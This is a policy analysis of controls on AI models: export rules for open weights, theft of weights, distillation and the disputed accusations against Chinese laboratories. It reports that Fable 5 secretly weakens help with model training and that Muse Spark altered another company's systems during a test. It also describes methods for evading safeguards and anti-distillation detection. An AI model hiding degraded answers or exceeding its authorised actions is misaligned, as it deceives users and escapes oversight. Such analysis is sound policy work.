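Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy identifies the likely ones in the United States as platforms such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run copies for their customers. Most people get or use the weights in one of these two ways, and American law binds all four companies.

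With the right legal authority, the government could have the official download page removed and bar American platforms from hosting copies, cloud companies from offering the model, and other businesses from building it into products. A bank in Chicago and its software suppliers would obey. If officials mainly worry about American firms depending on Chinese technology, such an order would achieve most of what they want.

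A ban would do much less to stop an attacker, who needs only one copy. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, expects that a US ban would stop legitimate companies while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding, and notes that governments still ban guns and copyright infringement. The gun comparison is weak, because a smuggler has to carry each gun across a border, whereas one copy of a file can supply everyone. Copyright is a closer comparison. Enforcement has made pirated films less convenient to find, which deters casual viewers, but a determined person can usually still get one.

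In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta had some copies taken down, but others were already circulating through file-sharing networks.

Officials also can't use an order to find out who has the weights or to repair existing copies. Users may have trained the model further and passed on the results under new names. The developer often has no legal control over these users either. DeepSeek, for example, publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them.

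MacCarthy accepts that users and data centres outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks, and thinks Washington would have more leverage if every model, open or closed, had to pass US government safety tests before entering the American market.

### Published weights in US export law

The exception for published software in section 734.7 fits downloadable weights well, though it is a doubtful defence for Fable 5. Software or technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it, for instance from an open website. The Harvard Law Review traces the exception to First Amendment values of free access to information.

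BIS can narrow the exception by changing its regulations. It did this in 2020 for computer files that let a machine make a firearm, some of which stay controlled even after someone posts them online. A similar rule for weights would give BIS authority over American developers' decisions to publish them and over American websites that host them. The rule would probably face a free-speech challenge, and it could not recover copies already abroad.

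The United States came closest to a standing control on weights with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* called it the first export controls on AI models. BIS (2025) applied the rule only to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that freely available weights were exempt. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes as adjustable.

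In explaining the rule, BIS judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models trailed the best closed ones. The rule also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in guarding their weights when better ones are free.

This meant the control would shrink whenever a developer anywhere published a stronger model. If the rule had still been in force this autumn, many American models might have become exempt because of GLM-5.3, which came from a laboratory in Beijing. The number would have depended on whether officials judged GLM-5.3 by its overall scores or by its skill at building exploits.

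No company ever had to get a licence for its weights under the rule. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the compliance deadline as 15 May 2025. Two days before it, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS also told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

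### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can use the model much as if its developer had published them, whatever happens to the official service. A thief who took only Fable 5's weights would not have Anthropic's classifiers, so the theft would amount to stealing Mythos 5 as well.

A recall cannot disable a stolen copy, and it does little to prevent theft. Fable 5's weights were still stored on disks while the model was offline. A developer could reduce the risk of theft during a recall by deleting the copies in its cloud partners' data centres, but it would need to keep at least one copy to repair the model.

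The best-documented cases are leaks of weights that a developer had already shared, as with LLaMA, or thefts of other secrets. In early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the previous year and taken details about its technology, but had not reached the systems that held the models. Also in 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing designs for AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies.

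The June rumour about a China-linked group concerned access to Mythos and possible distillation, and the group would have little need for either if it had the weights. None of this rules out a successful theft, because an intelligence agency that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret.

The usual framework for judging how well a laboratory protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND. It describes 38 ways to attack weights and five levels of security. A laboratory at the first level can stop amateurs, and one at the second can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third level is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fourth is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state hackers. A laboratory at the fifth level could withstand the most capable governments even if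 stealing its weights were a top priority for them. RAND thought no laboratory could reach that level without years of work and help from the national security agencies.

Companies have described their security in more modest terms than the top of that scale. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous abilities, but these are targets and don't describe the company's actual defences. Outsiders can't easily check either company's security, partly because publishing the details would help attackers.

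One of Anthropic's measures was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At ten megabits per second, a thief would need almost 26 days to copy a model the size of Kimi K3, compared with six hours on a gigabit line. This gives the security team time to notice the theft. The limit does not help against an insider who can carry the weights out on a disk, or a thief who finds a route it does not cover.

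### The case for and against publishing weights

People who want to restrict open weights emphasise that a developer who publishes a dangerous model cannot take it back, while one who waits can still publish later if the model turns out to be safe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, makes this argument and notes that no common standard exists for deciding when to publish an advanced model. It proposes tiers of openness, with more access for models whose developers have shown them to be safe.

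Being able to delay publishing a model's weights is less useful if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model. If the competitor will do so in two months, waiting delays attackers by two months at most. That time could still matter a great deal if defenders use it to fix software.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. A hospital's security team can run a downloaded model on its own machines to inspect code that the hospital cannot send to an outside company. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should keep a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely. Researchers can also examine what happens inside an open model and repeat one another's experiments on the same version.

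The June order gave customers a reason to avoid depending on a single supplier. Legion LegalTech went to court over losing Fable 5, but a competitor that had built on downloaded weights would have kept its model. A sudden recall cannot disable a copy of the weights that someone else holds, whether the holder is a business or an attacker.

An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access, because developers would have to check who their users were, and that the controls would probably do little about misuse at home. Another Just Security essay argues that export controls can buy time but cannot decide who leads in AI when developers everywhere build on open-weight models. These are good objections to controlling every open model, but they are weaker against restricting only the few models that would give attackers something new, if testers can identify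 those models before publication.

The main camps disagree less about restricting open-weight models than their rhetoric suggests. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google added their names within a day, but Anthropic and Amazon did not sign, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. More than 230 organisations eventually signed. After critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, Dario Amodei denied it. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with free models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

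People still disagree about how dangerous a model must be before somebody may stop its publication, and about who decides. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, left both questions open when it studied open weights in 2024. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks and keep the option of restricting the weights later.

### Proposals in Washington

The Trump administration's voluntary review of new models does not cover open-weight ones. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told company executives on 4 August they were considering an extension. Forkast reports that even an extended framework would not restrict open models that developers had already released. A review therefore has to come before publication to be of much use. MacCarthy points out that the exemption treats similar products from the same company differently. Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 altered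 an outside company's systems during a security test, yet Meta could publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, without government review.

Other proposals target Chinese developers, whom American companies accuse of distilling their models. An essay in Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table". By mid-October Washington had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

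The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Adding Moonshot AI to it would make it harder for the company to get American technology, but would not in itself stop Americans from downloading the weights that Moonshot gives away. Sanctions could forbid more kinds of dealings, though a free file of weights might fall under the exemption for informational materials.

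### China's policy on open weights

Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, Beijing has more power than Washington over which weights are published next. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and infers that it did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and stronger control of AI risks, which Webster reads as a balance that Beijing has yet to settle. That month Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

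On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft's criteria for large models include 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) or a global top-ten ranking on certain assessments, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Chan (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold.

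The Chinese draft and the June letter treat hosted models in opposite ways. Under the draft, a Chinese company exports technology if it installs a restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre, but not if it runs the model on its own servers to answer foreigners' questions. If American law had drawn this distinction, Lutnick could have controlled copies of Fable 5's weights but not its ordinary use.

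The Chinese ministries' draft would make it easy to publish weights, even though publication makes the technology available to everyone. Open-source releases would get automatic licences, granted more or less on filing, according to Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua. Technology that is already public would be exempt, much as in American law. The licence would give Beijing a record of each release and perhaps a chance to intervene, but the draft is plainly not meant to end open publication.

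The draft's effect on a model that is good at hacking is less clear. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 can do both, and anyone could already download it when EconoTimes published *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Z.ai might be unable to publish a successor if officials put it in the banned category, but an automatic licence might be enough if they put it in the restricted one.

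A registration requirement took effect immediately for some transfers, including licences for use abroad. Read literally, this could cover the MIT licence, but the ministries' promise to ease open-source releases suggests they had private deals in mind. Public consultation on the main draft closed on 15 November.

DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December. The company now requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing the weights, and it will test models without their outside filters before publishing them. It compares each model with competing models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

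| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce risk, tests without filters and ethics committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin, and ethics committee approval |

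Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the policy uses the best open-weight model as a baseline, so a competitor's release can loosen the requirements. Once GLM-5.3 was public, DeepSeek could treat a model slightly weaker at hacking as L1. That makes sense for a single release, because the weaker model adds little that attackers cannot already get. But if several developers apply the same reasoning and each occasionally publishes something a little stronger, the baseline can rise substantially without anyone approving a large increase.

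DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full safety analyses for the most capable models. Its ethics committee will decide whether the safety margin is wide enough. If the committee approves a model and later changes its mind, DeepSeek can close its own service but cannot get the published weights back.

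## Distillation: training a new model on another model's answers

A developer that cannot download or steal Fable 5's weights can still distil it by paying for its answers and training another model on them. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. The student has its own weights, its own name and usually a different owner, so an order that names only the teacher does not cover the student.

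Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Hugging Face, describes how Moonshot AI trained several specialist models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, and then distilled them into one. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

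### How a developer distils a hosted model

The developer first chooses prompts that exercise the skill it wants the new model to learn. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any customer might send that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

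A program then sends the prompts and saves the answers, which the developer filters. The developer can run any code and discard what fails, and can compare answers to mathematics problems with known solutions. It also removes refusals and duplicates. The remaining answers can be better than the teacher's average answer, because filtering removes many of the mistakes.

Finally, the developer trains the student by showing it a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then adjusting its weights to make the teacher's next word more likely. The developer repeats this through the whole collection. The student is normally already a capable model that has learned from trillions of words of other text. Distillation comes late in its training and takes far less computing than the earlier stages.

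A teacher model can also help train a student model without supplying answers to copy. The developer can ask the teacher to write practice tasks or to grade the student's attempts. The grades then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for this purpose.

### What the text of an answer leaves out

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can see all the probabilities. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the tokens it picked, although some providers also reveal the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens.

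Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean (2015) showed how much the probabilities can teach in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. If zᵢ is the score of candidate i, its probability is

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the "temperature". Raising T makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher has to complete "The capital of Australia is" and scores Canberra at 5, Sydney at 2 and "carrot" at 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95, 5 and 1 per cent. At T = 4 they are 57, 27 and 16 per cent, so the student can see clearly that Sydney is a much more sensible mistake than "carrot".

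The student minimises a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the ones it should make:

L = α · T² · H(p(T), q(T)) + (1 − α) · H(y, q(1))

Here p is the teacher's set of probabilities, q is the student's, and y is the correct answer. H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when q matches p. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between matching the teacher and matching the correct answers. A high temperature T weakens the teacher's influence on training by roughly a factor of T², and multiplying by T² restores it.

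Hinton and his colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. In one experiment they removed every 3 from the examples they used to train the student model. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher model gave to "3" for images of other digits.

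Someone training on text alone loses most of this information. The training only makes the teacher's chosen words more likely, so the student learns that the answer was Canberra but not that Sydney came second. The distiller could ask the same question 1,000 times and see Sydney about 47 times, but would have to pay for 1,000 answers to estimate one probability. This is one reason distilling a hosted model takes so many requests.

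### How much skill transfers

Text alone can still transfer a great deal. In January 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported two experiments in their paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 text samples, some 600,000 of which were worked reasoning problems. For a direct comparison, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's answers.

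| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| 32B model trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 40.2% |
| 32B model distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 65.9% |

The distilled model came close to its teacher's performance, unlike the model trained on its own attempts. But DeepSeek owned the teacher, R1, and could use its full written reasoning as well as its final answers, advantages that an outsider lacks.

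Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32B model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning collected from a hosted Google model. Its score on the AIME, a 30-question mathematics test, rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent. Training on all 59,000 examples they had gathered brought it to 53.3 per cent, a gain of just one more question. Since 1,000 examples are too few to teach a model competition mathematics from scratch, it must have had most of the knowledge already, and the examples mainly taught it to work at length before answering.

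A student model can also pick up its teacher's style without its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The students learned to sound confident and well organised, and human raters judged about 70 per cent of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

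These results are compatible because the students of 2023 were weak models learning from general conversation, while those of 2025 were stronger and learned from worked problems with answers that a program could check. Distillation therefore works best when the student already knows the subject and the distiller can tell good answers from bad ones. The highest-scoring model is also not always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha et al., 2025) found that the open-weight model QwQ-32B taught students better than R1 did, although R1 scored higher on the tests. If Fable 5 goes offline, Opus 4.8 may teach many skills nearly as well.

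A student model that only copies its teacher's answers generally can't get ahead of it, but a developer can if it also does its own research, learns from several teachers and then continues with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers reported that reinforcement learning brought their distilled models significant further gains. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim in September that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," reported in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), is therefore wrong about developers that do more than copy.

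### Cyber, chemical and biological skill

Fable 5's classifiers hand dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, so a distiller would collect few direct answers about weapons or attacks. The best evidence that distillation can still pass on some of the dangerous skill is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa et al., 2026). The researchers asked a safeguarded frontier model harmless questions that would not trigger its safeguards, in areas of chemistry close to a dangerous one. They then trained an open-weight model on the answers and tested it on hazardous chemical synthesis and processing. The training closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the open-weight model and a frontier model without safeguards. A stronger teacher and more answers both increased the effect.

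The study tested only what the models could explain, not what a person could make in a laboratory with their help. Still, it weakens the case for relying on output filters alone. Anthropic's wide safety margin on Fable 5 may help because it also blocks many related questions, though this annoys chemists.

Distillation is probably less useful for biology than for hacking. An attack program either works or fails, so the distiller can test each answer in minutes and later train the student model on its own attempts. Testing a laboratory protocol takes equipment and weeks of work, and much of the skill involved is hands-on.

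The evidence that distillation transfers cyber skill is indirect. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported targeted coding, tool use and long tasks done without human help. An autonomous attacker needs all three abilities, and the requests used to copy them don't have to mention an attack. But a developer can also build cyber skill through its own reinforcement learning, so GLM-5.3's working browser exploits are not in themselves evidence that Z.ai copied another developer's model.

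### The accusations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says Chinese laboratories gained access anyway, through resellers running large networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic published its first figures on this in February 2026. In June it wrote to US senators that Alibaba had carried out the largest known attack of this kind on Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

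| Company accused | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

Anthropic says it identified the February culprits from internet addresses, shared infrastructure and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it traced accounts in the DeepSeek case to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

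OpenAI made similar accusations in a February memo to the House select committee on China. It said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. Mahmood told the same committee in April that other American companies, including Google and xAI, had also accused Chinese companies.

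That month the White House also accused foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation, in a memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that he offered no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into K3.

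The government made its fullest statement on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, adding StepFun and Z.ai to the four that Anthropic had accused. They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3 and that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

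### The replies, and what outsiders could confirm

Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied sarcastically to Kratsios on X that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports this reply and objections from researchers, some of whom pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

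Xian's dates leave out the three days in June. The blogger ignacyr notes in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper* that Fable 5 first went on sale on 9 June, 37 days before K3's launch. More importantly, Moonshot would not have had to train all of K3 in that time. It could have finished the long first stage of training in the spring and added Fable 5's answers near the end. Thirty-seven days is tight for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but the timing does not rule out distillation.

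Chinese commentators also point to K3's original design. 胡 (2026) argues in *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行*, published in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, that copying could not have produced such a strong model. The article cites Moonshot's technical report, in which the company says new methods made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2. This is good evidence that Moonshot's engineers are skilled, but it has little bearing on the accusation, because a developer can invent a new architecture and still train it on another model's answers.

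Users have noticed that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. This doesn't prove that Moonshot distilled Claude, because the internet is now full of conversations with Claude, and a model can pick up the name from them. Those conversations could also explain similar answers to the same prompts. K3's use of the name would be strong evidence of distillation if Moonshot had otherwise trained it only on its own data and on text from before Claude existed.

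The September advisory gives more detail than earlier accusations, but some of it is unconvincing. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

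The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. Anthropic's own figures make that hard to believe of DeepSeek. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. A small amount of well-chosen data can matter a lot late in training, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies, but it still had to build the rest of the model.

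China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to ABC News. China's commerce ministry said distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). That description of the technique is accurate, but it does not address the allegation about tens of thousands of fake accounts.

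Outsiders can't settle the matter because the evidence is in the companies' private logs. The government agrees with Anthropic, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with the authorities and the agencies may be partly repeating what it told them. Chinese laboratories probably collected Claude's answers on a large scale, since several American companies describe the same methods and Anthropic gives specific grounds for its attributions. It is far less certain how much those answers improved the Chinese models. If Moonshot did train K3 on Fable 5's answers, the most worrying skill did not transfer, since K3 completed none of ExploitBench's browser attacks.

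### Three days of Fable 5

How much could a distiller have collected in the three days before the June order? Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, which is 45 days, so it averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. (It ended four days before Fable 5's launch, and the figures below are hypothetical.)

| Assumption | Answers in three days |
|---|---|
| All traffic goes to Fable 5 from the first hour | 1,920,000 |
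| Half the traffic goes to Fable 5, starting after 24 hours, as with MiniMax | 640,000 |
| The same, and one answer in four survives filtering | 160,000 |

The highest figure is more than twice the number of samples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. The lowest is a fifth of DeepSeek's number but 160 times what Muennighoff and colleagues used. A distiller that already had accounts could therefore have collected a useful set of samples before Lutnick signed anything.

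Few of the answers would have been about hacking. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 640,000 prompts asked for attack code and that Fable 5's classifiers missed one in 100 of those. The distiller would then have 320 answers containing attack code. Training on them might improve a student model that was already good at security work, but it would do little for one that wasn't.

If the distiller had continued at the same pace for the 18 days of the order, it would have collected another 5.8 million answers. The recall stopped that, at least until Fable 5 returned on 1 July. How much those answers would have helped depends on the skill being trained. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 barely improved their model's mathematics, whereas Kaunismaa and colleagues found that more data kept improving their student model's chemistry.

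A recall could not retrieve the answers from the first three days. At 2,000 tokens each, 640,000 answers take up about five gigabytes and fit on a phone. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic, so it could work out which accounts had collected them, but it could not delete the copies. A recall also would not affect a student model that had finished training. If Moonshot did use Fable 5, whatever K3 learned from it was released with K3's weights, which Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says the company had promised to publish on 27 July.

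An order against every model derived from Fable 5's weights would miss student models, because their weights come from somewhere else. Officials could try to cover them with an order against every model trained on Fable 5's answers, but someone would have to prove where the training data came from, which is hard, as it has been in the argument over K3.

The shutdown did more to hinder distillation than the export control that prompted it would have done alone. The accused companies gained access by posing as other customers, so if Anthropic had cut off only foreigners, a distiller whose accounts looked American would have kept its access.

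### Making distillation harder

Providers can make fraudulent accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers most often exploited. Students and small companies use the same routes to get cheap access, so honest applicants now face stricter checks too. This does little to stop distillers, because resellers replace banned accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests.

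Distillation is hard to detect because the traffic can look normal. The Alibaba campaign's 28.8 million exchanges averaged about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer can easily exceed. The September advisory suggests watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, but enthusiastic new subscribers also do this.

Because distillers are rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags honest customers. Suppose a provider has 100 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones used for distillation, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging one honest account in 1,000. It flags 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest ones, so about four out of five flagged accounts are honest. The provider can reduce these errors by looking for accounts that act together, though a careful distiller will try to avoid such patterns.

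Fable 5 switches suspected distillers to Opus 4.8 and notifies them. The notice is fair to customers the classifier has wrongly flagged, but it also lets real distillers know which answers to discard. The three agencies instead recommend subtly altering the answers to make them less useful for training. A wrongly flagged programmer would then pay for worse code without ever finding out why.

Anthropic has already used hidden limits for a related purpose. According to its launch text, quoted in AINews' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 gives less effective help with building frontier language models, through methods such as changing the user's prompt. Unlike the distillation safeguards, these limits are invisible to the user, so a university researcher studying how to train models cannot tell whether a weak answer was deliberately weakened.

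Providers can also hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI did this with o1 in September 2024, showing users a summary instead and citing competition as one reason. Hiding the reasoning removes the material that made R1 and the Google model such good teachers, but it also makes it harder for users to check how the model reached an answer. DeepSeek allegedly got around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that actually produced the answer, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps are sound.

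None of these measures works well against laboratories that buy conversations second-hand. A reseller can save its genuine customers' conversations and sell the transcripts to a laboratory, while the provider sees only real people asking real questions. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) treats this as much harder to stop than direct collection.

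### Bills and orders on distillation

American law gives providers little beyond a contract to enforce. Distillers break the terms of use, but suing a company in Hangzhou over fake accounts is unlikely to succeed, and copyright probably does not cover the model's answers. Kratsios's April memo (NSTM-4), which did not ban anything, committed the government to sharing intelligence with AI companies and exploring ways to hold distillers accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

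The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. The bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it, arguing that it would give the United States time to develop AI safely.

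Critics of the bill worry that its definition of an attack depends heavily on whether someone broke a provider's terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so who risks federal sanctions would depend on a private contract. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports a proposal to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That rule would be better because it would cover the conduct that Anthropic describes but not a graduate student who trains a small model on a few thousand answers from an account in her own name. Critics also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists, which would have helped in the dispute over K3.

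Sanctions could deter companies that want American customers, chips or investors, but they also risk retaliation. China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese AI companies. A milder bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology draw up guidance on countering distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). The guidance would be most useful to smaller providers, which can't afford the detection systems that Anthropic and OpenAI have built.

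## What earlier controls on encryption, intrusion software and chips achieved

The June order had a new kind of target, but the United States had long tried to keep useful technology out of foreign hands. It restricted encryption for about fifty years, agreed with other countries in 2013 to restrict hacking tools, and began restricting advanced AI chips in 2022. Encryption spread anyway, but advanced chips are still scarce in China, so this history can be used to argue either that controls on AI models will fail or that they will work. A hosted model is software, like encryption, but its owner can withhold it much as a manufacturer can withhold a chip.

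### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War almost all the buyers were governments and armies, so the State Department controlled every encryption product as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a seller needed a separate licence for each customer, and that approval could take months. Officials could refuse a licence even if the customer would buy the same thing elsewhere.

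Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security on quick export approval for encryption with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

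| Key length | When companies could export it fairly freely | Time to break it on the 1992 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1992 | 1 month |
| 56 bits | 1998 | About 5,500 years |
| 128 bits | 2000 | About 2.6 × 10²⁵ years |

The 1998 concession on 56-bit encryption was less generous than it looks. Two months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had broken a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

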